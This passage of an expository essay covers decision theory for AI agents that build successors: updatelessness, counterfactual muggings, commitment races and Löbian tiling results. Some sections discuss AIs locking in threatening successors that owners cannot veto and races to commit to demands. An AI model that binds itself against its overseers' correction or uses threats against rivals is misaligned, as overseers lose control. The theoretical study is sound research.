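| Take both boxes, bet "wrong" | $175 | −$25 |

The agent trusts the predictor, so it will bet "right" at the second stage. It knows this, so if it is confident that the predictor expected one box, it should take one box and collect $125. But given that prediction, taking both boxes and betting "wrong" would earn $175. The agent's two choices are each causally best, but it knows that together they make a worse plan than this one.

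Schwarz answers that the agent never controls both choices at once. When it picks a box, its later bet is like somebody else's act. This is a good defence of an agent that decides step by step, but an agent that writes a successor's code for both stages controls both choices. It has to compare whole plans, and CDT's verdict on a whole plan can differ from its verdicts on the separate steps.

### Advice and design

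Abram Demski, who co-wrote *Embedded Agency*, thinks it is a mistake to ask separate questions about acts and policies. In what he calls the advice stance, decision theory is about what to tell someone who already has certain beliefs and options. In the design stance, it is about which decision procedure to build, so a decision problem includes how an agent's decision procedure affects the situations it meets.

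His main example is another version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. Omega always fills the small box, and fills the large one only if it predicts that the agent, on seeing the large box full, would leave the small one. Suppose the large box is full. From the advice stance, CDT and EDT both favour taking both boxes, since the agent can see the money. From the design stance, we compare how each kind of agent does when it faces the problem. A CDT agent finds the large box empty because Omega predicts it would take both, while a UDT agent would leave the small box and so finds the large one full. If the small box holds $1,000 and a full large box holds $1,000,000, the UDT agent gets $999,000 more.

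If Omega is perfect, a CDT agent never sees the full box, except perhaps in Omega's imagination. Demski thinks we need to notice when an agent can't end up in the situation a problem describes. In the Smoking Lesion problem, for instance, a lesion causes both cancer and a tendency to smoke. If everyone follows CDT and likes smoking, everyone smokes, so smoking can't be a sign of the lesion. It would be unfair to blame a theory for how it performs there, because the agent would have false beliefs about its own situation.

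Demski therefore asks that an agent's beliefs after each observation match the true probabilities given that observation. If we accept this condition and judge agents by their average results, UDT does best in both the transparent-box problem and counterfactual mugging. He also describes a stricter condition, under which an agent that exists only in Omega's imagination must know that it might be imaginary. This condition favours agents that update on what they see, much as the possibility of being a simulation gave CDT agents a reason to take one box. So the design stance alone doesn't settle whether agents should update on what they see. Demski prefers the first condition because it seems more general, but says he could come to think the two are equally general.

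He also admits that UDT has a drawback. A UDT agent needs a prior to choose a policy, and the decision problem doesn't include one, so whoever builds the agent must supply it. So no single UDT agent does best in every problem, and it is unclear what a sensible prior would contain, including which mathematical truths it should take for granted. CDT and EDT agents can work from their current beliefs, though a CDT agent also needs to know what causes what. The drawback is small if the agent already comes with a prior, as in many formal models.

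Demski's broader objection to separate verdicts is that an agent is a collection of decisions with a shared purpose, so good advice shouldn't make those decisions conflict. The threat example shows such a conflict. Before the theft, X would pay up to $8,900 to install the disposition to retaliate. If it kept its CDT reasoning and somehow acquired the disposition anyway, it would pay almost $100,000 after the theft to remove it. But Demski allows for an agent that cares only about what happens in the world it finds itself in, and such an agent may refuse to pay in counterfactual mugging. He says he hasn't worked out the details.

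The design stance suits someone choosing a successor, because X needs to know what will happen if it installs a certain way of deciding. It is less convincing to someone already in trouble. With a perfect predictor, the awkward situation never arises for a well-designed agent. With a threat that works 99% of the time, it arises once in a hundred cases, and the best design is the one that loses $110,000 when it does. A successor still free to choose would then have good reason to ask for advice, and its average over the other 99 cases wouldn't help it.

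### Approving the installation but not the act

The people deciding whether to trust X are in the designer's position. If they share its aims and accept its figures, they should approve of the threatener, because an expected loss of $1,100 is better than a certain loss of $10,000. They can approve and still think that retaliating would be a mistake. Parfit describes a writer called Kate who cares so much about her books that she often works until she is exhausted and depressed. She believes that working so hard is irrational, but she could stop only by caring less about her books, which would make her life worse overall, so she thinks the overwork is worth accepting. X's owners can think of the retaliation the same way.

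As with the deputy in the counterfactual mugging, a veto would destroy the advantage, so the owners have to accept in advance that they may have to let the threatener do something they think is wrong. They also need to check X's calculation, which counted only X's own money and left out the harm that retaliation does to the rival. Owners who care about that harm may have reason to reject the installation itself.

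A retaliation that X allowed for is some evidence, though not proof, that X chose badly. Suppose the owners were 95% sure that the threat would deter the rival 99% of the time, and thought there was a 5% chance that it would work only half the time. The expected loss was then $3,795, so building the threatener was still the right choice. After one theft, the probability that the threat works only half the time rises from 5% to about 72%. The owners can stand by the original decision and still want to know how X arrived at its 99% estimate before they let it choose another successor.

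## Successors chosen before the relevant facts are known

X built the threatener without knowing whether the rival would steal, but it could do all the arithmetic it needed. Many agents have to choose a successor before they have finished calculating. Garrabrant also argues in his post that if such an agent X gains computing power over time and can rewrite itself, Son of X is the logically updateless version of X, meaning it follows a policy that X chose before working out certain mathematical facts.

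### A mugging on a digit of pi

Nesov also described a version of the counterfactual mugging that replaces the coin with a digit of pi too far along for the agent to compute yet. If the digit is even, Omega asks for the $10. If it is odd, Omega gives the $100 to an agent that would have paid had it been even.

At first, the agent gives each possibility a probability of 0.5, so paying is the better policy by $45, as with the coin. Later, the agent gets a faster computer and finds that the digit is even, so paying is now worth −$10.

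An agent told to ignore the digit when it chooses a policy, as a UDT agent ignores the coin, may still refuse to pay. To compare policies, it has to work out what each would lead to, and if it has a powerful computer, it may calculate the digit along the way. It then values paying at −$10 and refuses, without having used any observation. The usual models of UDT avoid this by assuming that the agent knows all of mathematics from the start and learns only by observing the world.

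Garrabrant's *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* explains why this matters for successors. An agent that doesn't yet know such a fact may foresee that learning it will make it act against its present wishes. It would then rather commit itself now, so it isn't reflectively stable. To be stable here, it has to choose its policy without any calculation beyond a certain difficulty. It can't avoid all calculation, because choosing a policy is itself a calculation. Being unsure of the axioms of mathematics isn't enough to make it stable. *A failed attempt at updatelessness using universal inductors* describes a design that failed because it confused ignorance about which logical theory holds with ignorance about the results of computations.

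### How the limited agent chooses

Garrabrant's argument has five steps:

1. Give the agent a small, fixed amount of computing power for choosing its policy. It takes account of every fact it can compute within that limit.
2. It treats harder facts as things it will observe later, and chooses what to do for each way they might turn out. In the mugging, it chooses "if the digit is even, pay".
3. A policy of this kind is equivalent to a program. A program can compute the hard facts and then take the action the policy assigns to them. Conversely, any program can serve as a policy, because the agent can simply do whatever the program outputs.
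4. So a logically updateless agent is a limited agent that chooses which program to run once it has more computing power.
5. An agent that can rewrite itself and expects more computing power makes the same choice, and the program it picks is its successor.

The argument leaves open how the limited agent compares programs. If it compares them as a CDT agent would, its successor is Son of CDT, and if it compares them as an EDT agent would, Son of EDT. Garrabrant therefore claims to have found a logically updateless version of each theory.

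"Updateless" here describes when the agent chooses its policy, and two updateless successors can behave differently. Because of the causal cutoff, if Omega predicts from an old snapshot of the parent, a CDT parent builds a successor that refuses to pay, but if Omega reads the successor's code, the parent builds one that pays. Both successors follow a policy chosen before anyone knew the digit, but only the second does what a UDT agent would do. Garrabrant's claim therefore gives Son of X some of the motivation he had said it lacked, since there are reasons to want an agent that sticks to an early policy, but it gives no new reason to want the causal cutoff.

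The claim also makes the complaint about opacity more serious. Garrabrant later observed that an agent that ignores a coin toss hands control to a simple rule it understands, such as "pay on heads", while a logically updateless agent hands control to something more powerful than itself that it doesn't understand. He classed this with the problem of how people could direct an AI more capable than they are.

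### Whose information should count

Normally, if two agents want the same thing and one knows more, the one that knows less should defer. In the digit case, however, the less informed agent gives the orders, and the successor must pay even if it has a proof that the digit is even. *Should logical probabilities be updateless too* compares the successor's position to being asked for money because 2 + 2 = 4.

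This complicates Christiano's argument that people who trust X should trust its choice of successor. Suppose X shares its owners' values, is perfectly calibrated and uses a decision rule they accept. The owners have a faster computer and already know that the digit is even, but X does not. X expects to gain $45 by building a successor that pays, while the owners expect to lose $10. Neither has made a mistake, and the owners would agree with X if they knew no more than it does.

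The owners can't get the better result in both cases by stepping in only when the digit is even, because Omega would foresee the veto, as it did with the deputy. To get the $45, they have to let X bind its successor before they find out the digit.

*A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty* describes a similar choice for two parties that plan to build an AI together but want different things from it. They could agree now on how much weight the AI should give each party's utility function, but those weights will probably look wrong once the parties know more about which outcomes are possible. Or they could give the AI both utility functions and let it work out a fair division later. By then, one party may turn out to have the weaker position, and it would lack the protection of an early agreement.

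### How long to think first

Wei Dai had proposed something like Garrabrant's scheme in 2011, and he pointed out a problem with it. Someone has to decide how much computing power the agent gets before it commits. If it gets too little, its judgements about mathematics may be so poor that it makes a terrible decision, but if it gets too much, it learns facts that it would have done better to ignore.

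In the mugging, an agent can go wrong by thinking too little or too long before it chooses. Paying is the better policy as long as the agent gives an even digit a probability below 10/11, or about 91%. An agent that has hardly thought might follow a crude rule of thumb and put the probability at 95%. It would then value paying at 0.95 × (−$10) + 0.05 × $100 = −$4.50 and refuse. An agent that thinks long enough to find that the digit is even also refuses. A poor judgement here costs $45 in expectation, but the loss could be larger if the same hasty agent were choosing a policy for everything its successor will ever do.

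In *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, Demski turns the scheme into a definite procedure using a logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements by running a kind of market in which programs bet on them. The probabilities improve as the inductor runs longer. The agent runs the inductor briefly and uses the early probabilities to choose a policy. It then runs the inductor for longer, and the policy uses the later probabilities to select an act. This agent pays in the mugging if the digit is too hard for the early stage to compute.

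It also does well in a version of Newcomb's problem called Agent Simulates Predictor. The agent has more computing power than the predictor, so it can simulate the predictor and learn what is in the opaque box before choosing. If it does, it will take both boxes whatever it finds. The predictor can work this out without running the agent's whole calculation, so it leaves the opaque box empty and the agent gets $1,000. But if the agent settles its policy at an early stage that the predictor can follow, it chooses to take only the opaque box and gets $1,000,000.

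Demski says this is "not quite just a reformulation of son-of-X". The early stage could select any program, including one that doesn't use the inductor. In the cases studied so far, though, most useful policies are short programs that leave the difficult reasoning to the inductor, which makes such a successor easier to understand than most. Demski still calls the procedure a dirty trick, because somebody has to choose the right length for the early stage. A shorter stage lets the agent pay in muggings on easier digits, but also makes it take crazier possibilities seriously.

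Garrabrant answered Dai by leaving the length as a parameter. He hoped to prove that if the parameter is high enough, the agent does well on all sufficiently distant problems. He admitted that this wouldn't solve the problem, though it might show what a solution would achieve.

Martín Soto, who worked on logical updatelessness with Demski, thinks no general solution exists. To know which facts the early stage should ignore, someone must already have thought about them or have lucky starting beliefs. Adding more stages between the early agent and the final act gives more protection against learning the wrong thing, but leaves more decisions to the least competent stage. One reply to Soto was that an agent may know a fact as long as it doesn't use it when choosing how to respond to that fact. Holding the fact back for a while also makes the agent's reasoning easier for others to follow, but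 someone still has to decide which facts to hold back and for how long.

### What Omega has to imagine

Unlike the result of the coin flip, the digit of pi couldn't have been different. When the digit is odd, Omega has to work out what the agent would have done if it had been even, and it isn't obvious what this means. An agent that checked the digit would have found that it was odd.

Nesov suggested that Omega could find the part of the agent's program that tests whether the digit is even, replace its output with the opposite answer, and run the rest. This works well if the program has only one such part. *Doubts about Updatelessness* points out that an advanced reasoner may calculate the same digit in many ways, some of them hard to recognize. Suppose the digit is odd and Omega examines two agents, A and B. It finds and alters B's calculations but misses A's. In Omega's altered version,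 B believes that the digit is even and refuses to pay. A still believes that it is odd, thinks that a promise to pay on an even digit will cost nothing, and pays. Omega therefore rewards A but not B because of how they calculate the digit, which violates the fairness assumption.

If A can count on Omega not noticing A's calculations, A does better than an agent that commits early. A keeps its $10 when it knows the digit is even and collects $100 when the digit is odd, for an average gain of $50, compared with $45 for the agent that always pays.

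*Doubts about Updatelessness* concludes that an agent should learn whatever the predictor leaves unchanged in its imagined scenario, and only then choose a policy. Its example is a mugging in which the agent pays $1 if a certain bit is 0 and receives $2 if the bit is 1. The agent may first look at a second bit, which matches the first 75% of the time. Suppose the predictor leaves this second bit unchanged. An agent that pays regardless of the second bit earns 0.5 × $2 − 0.5 × $1 = $0.50 on average. An agent that looks, and is willing to pay only if the second bit is 1, earns 0.5 × (0.75 × $2 − 0.25 × $1) = $0.625.

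This partly answers Dai. The early agent can safely think for as long as it likes about anything the predictor won't alter, but it has to know which things those are. For a digit of pi, that depends on the details of both programs.

### The race to commit

Dai also worried about several groups building AIs at once. Each group would have a reason to give its AI less time to think than would otherwise be best, because the AI could then commit before it learned of its rivals' commitments, and the rivals might take its commitment into account.

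Suppose two AIs have to divide $10. Each can either install a successor that insists on $8 or keep thinking and bargain later. If both keep thinking, they get $5 each. If only one insists, the other works this out and accepts $2. If both insist, they get nothing. An AI that already understands its rival's program will give in if the rival insists, since $2 is better than nothing. It does better if it installs the insistent successor before studying the rival, provided the rival studies it before deciding. The advantage goes to the AI whose decision the other takes into account, even if that AI doesn't act first, so an AI can gain by thinking less.

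*The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes the same pressure on any agent that chooses purely by expected consequences. Its example is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head straight for each other and each wants the other to swerve. A driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel wins, unless the other driver has just done the same. Kokotajlo warns that building a generally intelligent AI and letting it modify itself could lead to a disaster of this kind. *CLR's safe Pareto improvements research agenda*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, raises a similar concern that AIs might lock in successors with incompatible demands. It adds that commitments can help, because an AI could commit to cooperating only with AIs that make the same commitment.

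In the discussion of Garrabrant's post, Nesov suggested giving up on a single early policy. He compared the way UDT coordinates to securing cooperation in a Prisoner's Dilemma by making the players identical. That method fails when an agent's later versions have different amounts of computing power. He would fix the agent's values and let its decision procedures vary, so that its versions would bargain with each other as unrelated agents do. In the mugging, the version that finds an even digit would pay because it still cared about the case in which the digit is odd. Nesov admitted that he didn't know how to define values that apply to such different situations. Dai asked how anyone knew that unrelated agents could cooperate so generally.

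Another commenter wanted the early agent to be able to install only a limited successor, one that could ask a powerful oracle about each possible policy. Without this restriction, the commenter feared, agents could get stuck in blackmail that harmed them all. Dai doubted that the restriction would make much difference, since the successor could still build some other agent and hand over its resources. The commenter replied that time for decisions is limited, but conceded that closing the loophole might require too much, because all the later agents together would have to lack the computing power to simulate the first agent's oracle.

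### Policies that can change

Soto describes building a Son as committing to a whole policy for the future. He argues that an agent that always maximises expected value by its current beliefs can be sure of never wanting a different successor only if it keeps its present prior forever. He thinks real agents are more likely to let their early judgements change slowly. A small, fast part of the agent would choose long-lasting policies for the rest to follow, but that part would also learn and might eventually choose differently. In *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024), he suggests that fully updateless agents would probably do worse on average in complicated environments, because they could get stuck with bad priors and fail to coordinate.

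*In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (Demski, 2024) illustrates the cost of never changing. Suppose Omega returns every week with the same offer about the same digit of pi. If the digit had been odd, Omega would have given the agent $100 for every week in which it would have paid. A UDT agent that starts with a probability of 0.5 that the digit is odd pays $10 a week for as long as the offers continue, however obvious it becomes that the digit is even. After 100 weeks it has paid $1,000.

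Agents need broad priors to learn what kind of world they are in, but a UDT agent with a broad prior may never act on what it learns. Demski imagines a Lizard World, whose inhabitants reward agents that would refuse counterfactual muggings everywhere else. Suppose the reward is $1,000 and the agent's prior gives a 5% chance of being in Lizard World and a 95% chance of facing the mugging on Earth. Refusing is worth 0.05 × $1,000 = $50 and paying is worth 0.95 × $45 = $42.75, so the agent refuses on Earth, even after years of evidence that there are no lizards.

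As one remedy, Demski considers having the agent take every fact into account after a delay. With a delay of a year, the agent makes 52 payments on the digit and then stops. Before anyone knew the digit, that policy was worth 52 × $45 = $2,340, so the agent keeps some of the benefit of committing early.

One objection is that an agent that plans to update has a reason to turn itself into one that won't. Demski replies that this holds only if the agent trusts its prior. An agent that sees that its prior contains a lot of nonsense may not want a successor bound by it. When Demski wrote this, he knew of no proof that UDT agents would leave themselves unchanged, though he and colleagues sketched some results of that kind the following year.

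Demski also asks what people should do if they know exactly what they want an AI to achieve but can't decide which of two priors to give it. Suppose one prior correctly represents their beliefs, and the AI would cause what they consider a catastrophe if it gave both equal weight forever. They would want it to find out which prior was right and act on that one. People who aren't sure what they should believe therefore have a reason to let X's successor revise the prior it starts with, even if they agree with everything else about X.

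In *Open-minded updatelessness*, Macé, Clifton and Kollin study agents that haven't thought of some possibility. A closed-minded agent keeps its policy when a new possibility occurs to it. An open-minded agent works out what prior it should have started with, given what it can now conceive of, and follows the policy that this prior would have favoured.

In their example, Alice plays Chicken against a driver who can predict her. She gets 0 if she dares and the other driver swerves, −1 if she swerves after the other driver dares, and −10 if they crash. She plans always to dare, because the other driver will foresee this and swerve. But the other driver dares. Alice now realizes that some drivers are crazy and dare whatever she does. A closed-minded Alice dares anyway. An open-minded Alice might decide that she should have given a crazy driver a probability of 0.5 from the start. With that probability,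 always daring was worth 0.5 × (−10) = −5 and swerving whenever the other driver dares was worth −1, so she would swerve.

Even an open-minded Alice doesn't always do what is best given what she sees. If she decides that the right prior for a crazy driver was 5%, then the policy of always daring was worth −0.5, which is better than −1. She therefore dares and crashes, even though only a crazy driver would have dared against that policy.

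Being open-minded also lets other people exploit her. If an ordinary driver can foresee that daring will make her think of crazy drivers and swerve, he will dare for that reason, and she gets −1 instead of 0. Macé and colleagues show that an agent can't always both avoid this kind of exploitation and follow the best policy by its revised prior. They would rather accept the exploitation.

X may not make the same choice for its successor. Macé and colleagues think an open-minded agent would make itself closed-minded only if staying open took more computing, might lead it to beliefs or preferences it now rejects, or changed how others responded to it. A race to commit could give it the last reason, because rivals may find it easier to simulate a fixed policy than one that changes when the agent has a new idea.

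## When an agent can be shown to trust its successor

Whether an open-minded agent would keep its successors open-minded is part of a wider question about when an agent has grounds to leave its own way of choosing in place. Researchers say that a property "tiles" if agents that have it are not motivated to remove it from their later selves or successors. The word comes from tiling a floor, because the property repeats over time as a shape repeats across the floor. If the property that tiles is X's whole way of choosing, X is reflectively stable and Son of X chooses as X does.

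### Agents that act only on proofs

Early work on tiling concerned agents that act only on what they can prove. LessWrong's *tiling agents* explains that, for such an agent, trusting a successor means proving that whatever the successor concludes will be true. In 2013, Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff argued that a theorem by the logician Martin Löb obstructs such a proof, a problem they called the Löbian obstacle.

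Suppose a machine M manages a bank account and may make a purchase only after proving that the purchase is safe, meaning that it won't overdraw the account. M reasons in a formal system S, a set of axioms and rules that covers ordinary arithmetic and whose proofs a computer can check. M has designed a faster machine, M′, that would also reason in S and follow the same rule. Before handing over the account, M has to prove that M′ will make only safe purchases. It might try this argument:

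1. M′ makes a purchase only if S proves that the purchase is safe.
2. So if M′ makes some purchase b, S proves "b is safe".
3. Whatever S proves is true.
4. So b is safe.

M can establish the first step by reading the code of M′, and the second follows from it. The trouble is the third step, which asserts that S is sound. Write Prov_S(A) for the statement "S proves A", and S ⊢ A for the fact that S does prove A. M needs S to prove Prov_S(A) → A for every statement A of the form "b is safe". Löb's theorem limits when that can happen:

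If S ⊢ (Prov_S(A) → A), then S ⊢ A

In words, S can prove "if S proves A, then A is true" only for statements that S can prove anyway.

The theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, by which no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. Suppose S proves "if S proves A, then A". Adding "A is false" to S as an axiom gives a larger system, which proves that S doesn't prove A. But if S doesn't prove A, adding "A is false" to S creates no contradiction, so the larger system has proved its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, it must be inconsistent. Since adding "A is false" to S leads to a contradiction, S proves A.

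So M can complete the argument only for purchases that S can prove safe without mentioning M′. To approve M′ this way, M would have to prove in advance that every purchase M′ might make is safe, and then it would have little use for M′.

*Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness* (Weaver, 2013) describes related cases, most of them adapted from Yudkowsky and Herreshoff. In one, M keeps control and uses M′ only to prove theorems. M′ reports a proof that a purchase is safe. M knows that M′ reasons correctly in S, so it knows the proof will pass a check, but it still can't act until it has fetched the proof and checked every line. M can't act on its own reasoning either if it finds a short proof that S proves a purchase safe, but the proof in S is too long for any computer to write out.

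A programmer could handle both cases by letting M act on a proof of "S proves that this purchase is safe". That isn't enough for approving a successor, because M needs a conclusion about all of the successor's purchases at once. Weaver shows that no consistent system of this kind can always pass from "for every n, S proves A(n)" to "for every n, A(n)". Let A(n) be the statement "n does not encode a proof in S that 0 = 1". S can show that it proves each of these statements, because either n doesn't encode such a proof, which a finite check confirms, or it does, in which case S is inconsistent and proves everything. If S could then prove that no number encodes such a proof, it would have proved its own consistency.

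A machine can approve a successor that reasons in a weaker system. Let S₀ be ordinary arithmetic, let S₁ be S₀ plus every statement of the form "if S₀ proves A, then A", and define S₂ from S₁ and S₃ from S₂ in the same way. A machine that reasons in S₃ can approve a successor that reasons in S₂, which can approve one that reasons in S₁, and so on. After three handovers, the successor reasons in S₀ and can approve only machines that reason in parts of arithmetic. Starting at S₁₀₀₀ allows a thousand handovers, but each machine can prove less than the one that built it, which is a poor basis for self-improvement.

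Owners who already believe that S is sound can still see that M′ is as safe as M. M itself can't obtain these grounds for trusting M′, so X's refusal to install a successor doesn't always mean that the successor is unsafe.

Weaver's own remedy uses assertible statements, meaning statements that somebody would have a perfect rational justification for asserting. He constructs a system that proves that all its theorems are assertible. It avoids contradiction partly because it has no general rule that whatever is assertible is true. If the arithmetic he starts from is sound, the system never proves that a false arithmetical statement is assertible. A programmer could license M to act on assertible statements, but would have to decide that they are good enough to act on, because M can't derive the general rule that they are true.

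### From proofs to probabilities

Demski and colleagues credit Stuart Armstrong with observing, also in 2013, that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. An agent that maximises expected utility doesn't have to prove that its successor will never go wrong. Suppose M′ would earn an extra $500 a month, an overdraft would cost $10,000, and M puts the chance of an overdraft in any month at 0.1%. Handing over then has an expected value of $500 − 0.001 × $10,000 = $490 a month, so M can do it. M is very confident that what S proves is true, but it hasn't proved this, so Löb's theorem doesn't apply.

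Removing the obstacle allows M to trust M′ but doesn't give it a reason to. A CDT agent also reasons with probabilities, yet it wants to replace itself before the predictor in Newcomb's problem reads its code. A positive result has to show that agents with a particular decision rule would keep that rule in particular circumstances.

Armstrong didn't offer one. *Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)* tries to show that an agent that trusts its own later probabilities will approve of a later self that maximises expected utility. The argument relies on a property that its author found extremely plausible but wasn't sure logical inductors have.

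### Two versions of UDT

Demski and colleagues look for positive results about UDT, which seems well suited to this problem because it tells an agent to act as it would have wanted to commit to acting.

Trust in their sense means not preferring to modify the later agent, and it is always relative to a list of possible modifications. An agent might trust its later self when the only possible change is to the colour of its casing, but not when its decision rule could be changed. They also warn that a single desirable property will rarely tile alone. A cautious agent, for example, might stay cautious only while it keeps the goals that give it a reason for caution. It is therefore natural to test the whole design.

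Wei Dai proposed two versions of UDT. In both, p is the agent's prior, u is its utility, A_o is the set of actions open to it after observation o, and E_p is an expected value calculated from the prior. Let σ stand for the agent's own policy, whatever that turns out to be. "Argmax" means the option that makes the quantity after it as large as possible. The first version, UDT 1.0, chooses one response at a time:

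σ(o) = argmax over a in A_o of E_p(u | σ(o) = a)

The agent supposes "I respond to o with a", works out how well things would go on that supposition, and picks the best a. It doesn't update p on having seen o. The second version, UDT 1.1, chooses the entire policy at once:

σ = argmax over all policies π of E_p(u | σ = π)

Dai introduced this form of UDT, described earlier, because UDT 1.0 can fail to coordinate with itself. Demski and colleagues illustrate the failure with a game in which an agent presses either a red button or a green one. The experimenter then erases its memory of the press, tells it that this is the second time, and asks it to press again. The agent gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing for pressing one of each. It knows these rules throughout.

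UDT 1.1 compares the four possible policies, which are worth $10, $5, $0 and $0, and presses green twice. UDT 1.0 considers each press separately. If it gives probability r to its other self pressing red, then pressing green is worth (1 − r) × $10 and pressing red is worth r × $5, so it presses red whenever r is above two-thirds. If r is 0.9, for example, red is worth $4.50 and green only $1. If both selves do this, the agent gets $5 instead of $10.

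The trap depends on the agent being told which press it is making. If both occasions looked exactly alike, the agent would have one observation and one response to it, so supposing "I press green" would mean supposing that it presses green both times. UDT 1.0 would then always choose green.

### The theorem for whole policies

To represent rewriting in the theorems, Demski and colleagues mark certain actions as self-modifying and attach to each a list of the later responses it forces. Every such action also has a harmless lookalike. For a robot altering its circuits with a soldering iron, the lookalike is pretending to do so convincingly enough that no observer could tell.

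Take any policy π that includes rewrites. Replace each rewrite with its lookalike, and write the forced responses into the policy as ordinary choices. The result is the effective policy, eff(π), which produces the same outward behaviour with no rewriting at all. The first assumption is a version of the fairness assumption:

If eff(π₁) = eff(π₂), then E_p(u | σ = π₁) = E_p(u | σ = π₂)

One assumption is that policies that lead to the same behaviour do equally well. Some such assumption seems unavoidable, since otherwise an agent could do worse in some environments simply for leaving itself unchanged.

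Given this assumption, a UDT 1.1 agent never strictly prefers a policy that includes rewriting itself (Theorem 1). For any policy that includes a rewrite, the effective policy behaves the same way without one, so by fairness the two are worth exactly the same.

In the counterfactual mugging, suppose the agent can throw a switch before the coin toss that will force it to pay on heads. It could throw the switch and otherwise refuse to pay, or it could throw a dummy switch and pay on heads by choice. Omega sees an agent that pays on heads under both policies, so both are worth $45 and the working switch has no advantage over the dummy.

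"Never strictly prefers" allows a tie, so the agent could throw the working switch without violating the theorem, because it would lose nothing by doing so. If rewriting had even a small extra disadvantage, the agent would not rewrite itself. If it had a small extra benefit, such as freeing some memory, fairness would fail and the theorem wouldn't apply.

Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying because a single calculation fixes every response, so no earlier agent has to reason about how a later one will decide. Nobody could build a powerful agent that settled all its responses in one enormous calculation at the start. They want a result that satisfies what Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called the Vingean principle, under which an agent uses abstract reasoning to trust a successor whose actions it can't predict, as Deep Blue's programmers trusted their program without being able to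 predict its moves. UDT 1.0 looks more promising because it works out each response when that response is needed.

### The theorem for single choices

Suppose a UDT 1.0 agent in the button game could push green at the first press and also rewrite itself so that its later self must push green. With r at 0.9, that action is worth $10 to the agent, compared with $4.50 for red and $1 for green without the rewrite. The agent chooses the rewrite, so it doesn't trust its later self in the sense defined above.

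To get a theorem, Demski and colleagues have to rule such cases out. They do so with an assumption called Policy Coordination. Let π₁ be the list of responses that the agent in fact follows, and let π be any other policy:

If E_p(u | σ = π) ≥ E_p(u | σ = π₁), then for every o, E_p(u | σ(o) = π(o)) ≥ E_p(u | σ(o) = π₁(o))

A policy that is at least as good as the agent's own must also look at least as good when its responses are judged one at a time. The button game violates this condition when the agent presses red twice. Pressing green twice is the better policy, worth $10 rather than $5, but when r is 0.9, a single green press looks worse than a single red one.

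Theorem 2 is that, given fairness and Policy Coordination, a UDT 1.0 agent never strictly prefers an action that rewrites itself. The proof is by contradiction:

1. Suppose that after some observation o the agent strictly prefers a rewrite to every ordinary action. Then its policy π₁ includes that rewrite.
2. By fairness, eff(π₁) is worth as much as π₁.
3. By Policy Coordination, the response to o in eff(π₁) is therefore worth at least as much as the rewrite.
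4. But eff(π₁) contains only ordinary actions, so some ordinary action is as good as the rewrite, which contradicts the first step.

Demski and colleagues acknowledge that this explains little. The agent trusts itself because of what they call "a bold and unjustifiable assumption that it believes its own decisions are good", not because of anything in how it makes decisions. This doesn't explain why X should trust a successor like itself, only that X never gets into situations where it shouldn't trust one.

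### Reasoning about one's own decision rule

Theorem 3 reaches the same conclusion about UDT 1.0 through a longer argument, in which the agent reasons about how its later self will choose. The theorem replaces the earlier assumptions with five others. The table states each of the five in plain words, followed by what it means at the first press of the button game.

| Assumption | What it requires | In the button game |
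|---|---|---|
| Limited Self-Modification | A rewrite changes the response to exactly one other observation and can't force a further rewrite. | The agent can force the colour of the second press and nothing else. |
| Fine-Grained Fairness | A rewrite is worth as much as its lookalike, on the supposition that the agent would give the forced response anyway. | Pressing green and forcing green later is worth $10, as is pressing green twice by choice. |
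| Knowledge of Decision Procedure | The agent is certain that it will follow UDT 1.0, though it needn't know which action will result. | The second press will be whichever colour UDT 1.0 rates higher at that point. |
| Action Coordination | The agent is certain that the response its other self rates highest also belongs to the best pair of responses. | The second self will rate green higher. |
| Faith in Joint Argmax | If the agent supposes only that its other self will play its part in the best pair, whatever that is, it expects to do at least as well as if it named the pair. | "My later self will press the right colour" is worth at least $10, even before the agent knows which colour is right. |

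The proof compares a rewrite with leaving the later self alone. Fairness implies that the rewrite is worth the same as some pair of ordinary responses, one now and one later, and so no more than the best such pair. Faith in Joint Argmax implies that the agent does at least as well by choosing its half of the best pair now and supposing that its later self will supply the other half. Action Coordination lets the agent replace "the other half of the best pair" with "whatever my later self rates highest". The agent already knows that its later self will choose what it rates highest, so it can drop the supposition. The best ordinary action now is therefore worth at least as much as the rewrite. In the button game, both are worth $10.

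This comes closer to what Demski and colleagues wanted, because the agent can trust its later self by thinking about the rule it follows, without having to predict its actions. But the new assumptions aren't simply weaker than the old ones. Action Coordination still excludes the trap in the button game, where a second self that expects a red first press will rate red higher, although the best pair is two greens.

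Demski and colleagues also give an earlier version of the theorem, which requires that learning one response never change which other response is best. The button game fails this requirement whatever the agent expects, because the right second press depends on the first. The version in the table, which they consider better, allows the game as long as each self expects the other to press green.

They consider Faith in Joint Argmax "rather strong". The agent may not know which action its later self will choose, but it must either know how good that action will be or overestimate it. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is. Suppose an agent in the button game is only 90% sure that its later self's calculation will come out green. Relying on its later self to press the right colour is then worth $9 to it, and forcing green is worth $10,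 so it would pay up to $1 for the rewrite.

The proof also requires the agent to have accurate expectations about its own expectations, which can bring back paradoxes of self-reference. Christiano and others proposed a method for an agent to reason about its own probabilities without contradiction. According to Demski and colleagues, this method would give the proof a sounder basis, but no real computer could carry it out.

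They think later theorems could considerably relax the limit of one changed response per rewrite. They expect some limit to remain for agents that learn from experience, because a permanent rewrite has effects forever, and an agent must judge whether the rewrite was good before it has seen them all.

### Why a CDT agent distrusts itself

Demski and colleagues cite CDT in Newcomb's problem as an example of a decision theory failing this test. Suppose the predictor will read a CDT agent's code at midnight and offer it the boxes in the morning. At 11pm, for the reasons given earlier, the agent would rather force its morning self to take one box than let it choose for itself.

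Most of the conditions in the table hold here. The predictor responds only to what the agent will do, so the problem is fair. The rewrite changes a single response, and the agent knows exactly how it will decide in the morning. Coordination fails, because at 11pm the agent calculates that it would be best to take one box in the morning, but in the morning, with the prediction already made, it calculates that it is best to take both. The agent's self-knowledge makes this worse, since it would have less reason to rewrite itself if it were unsure whether it would still follow CDT in the morning.

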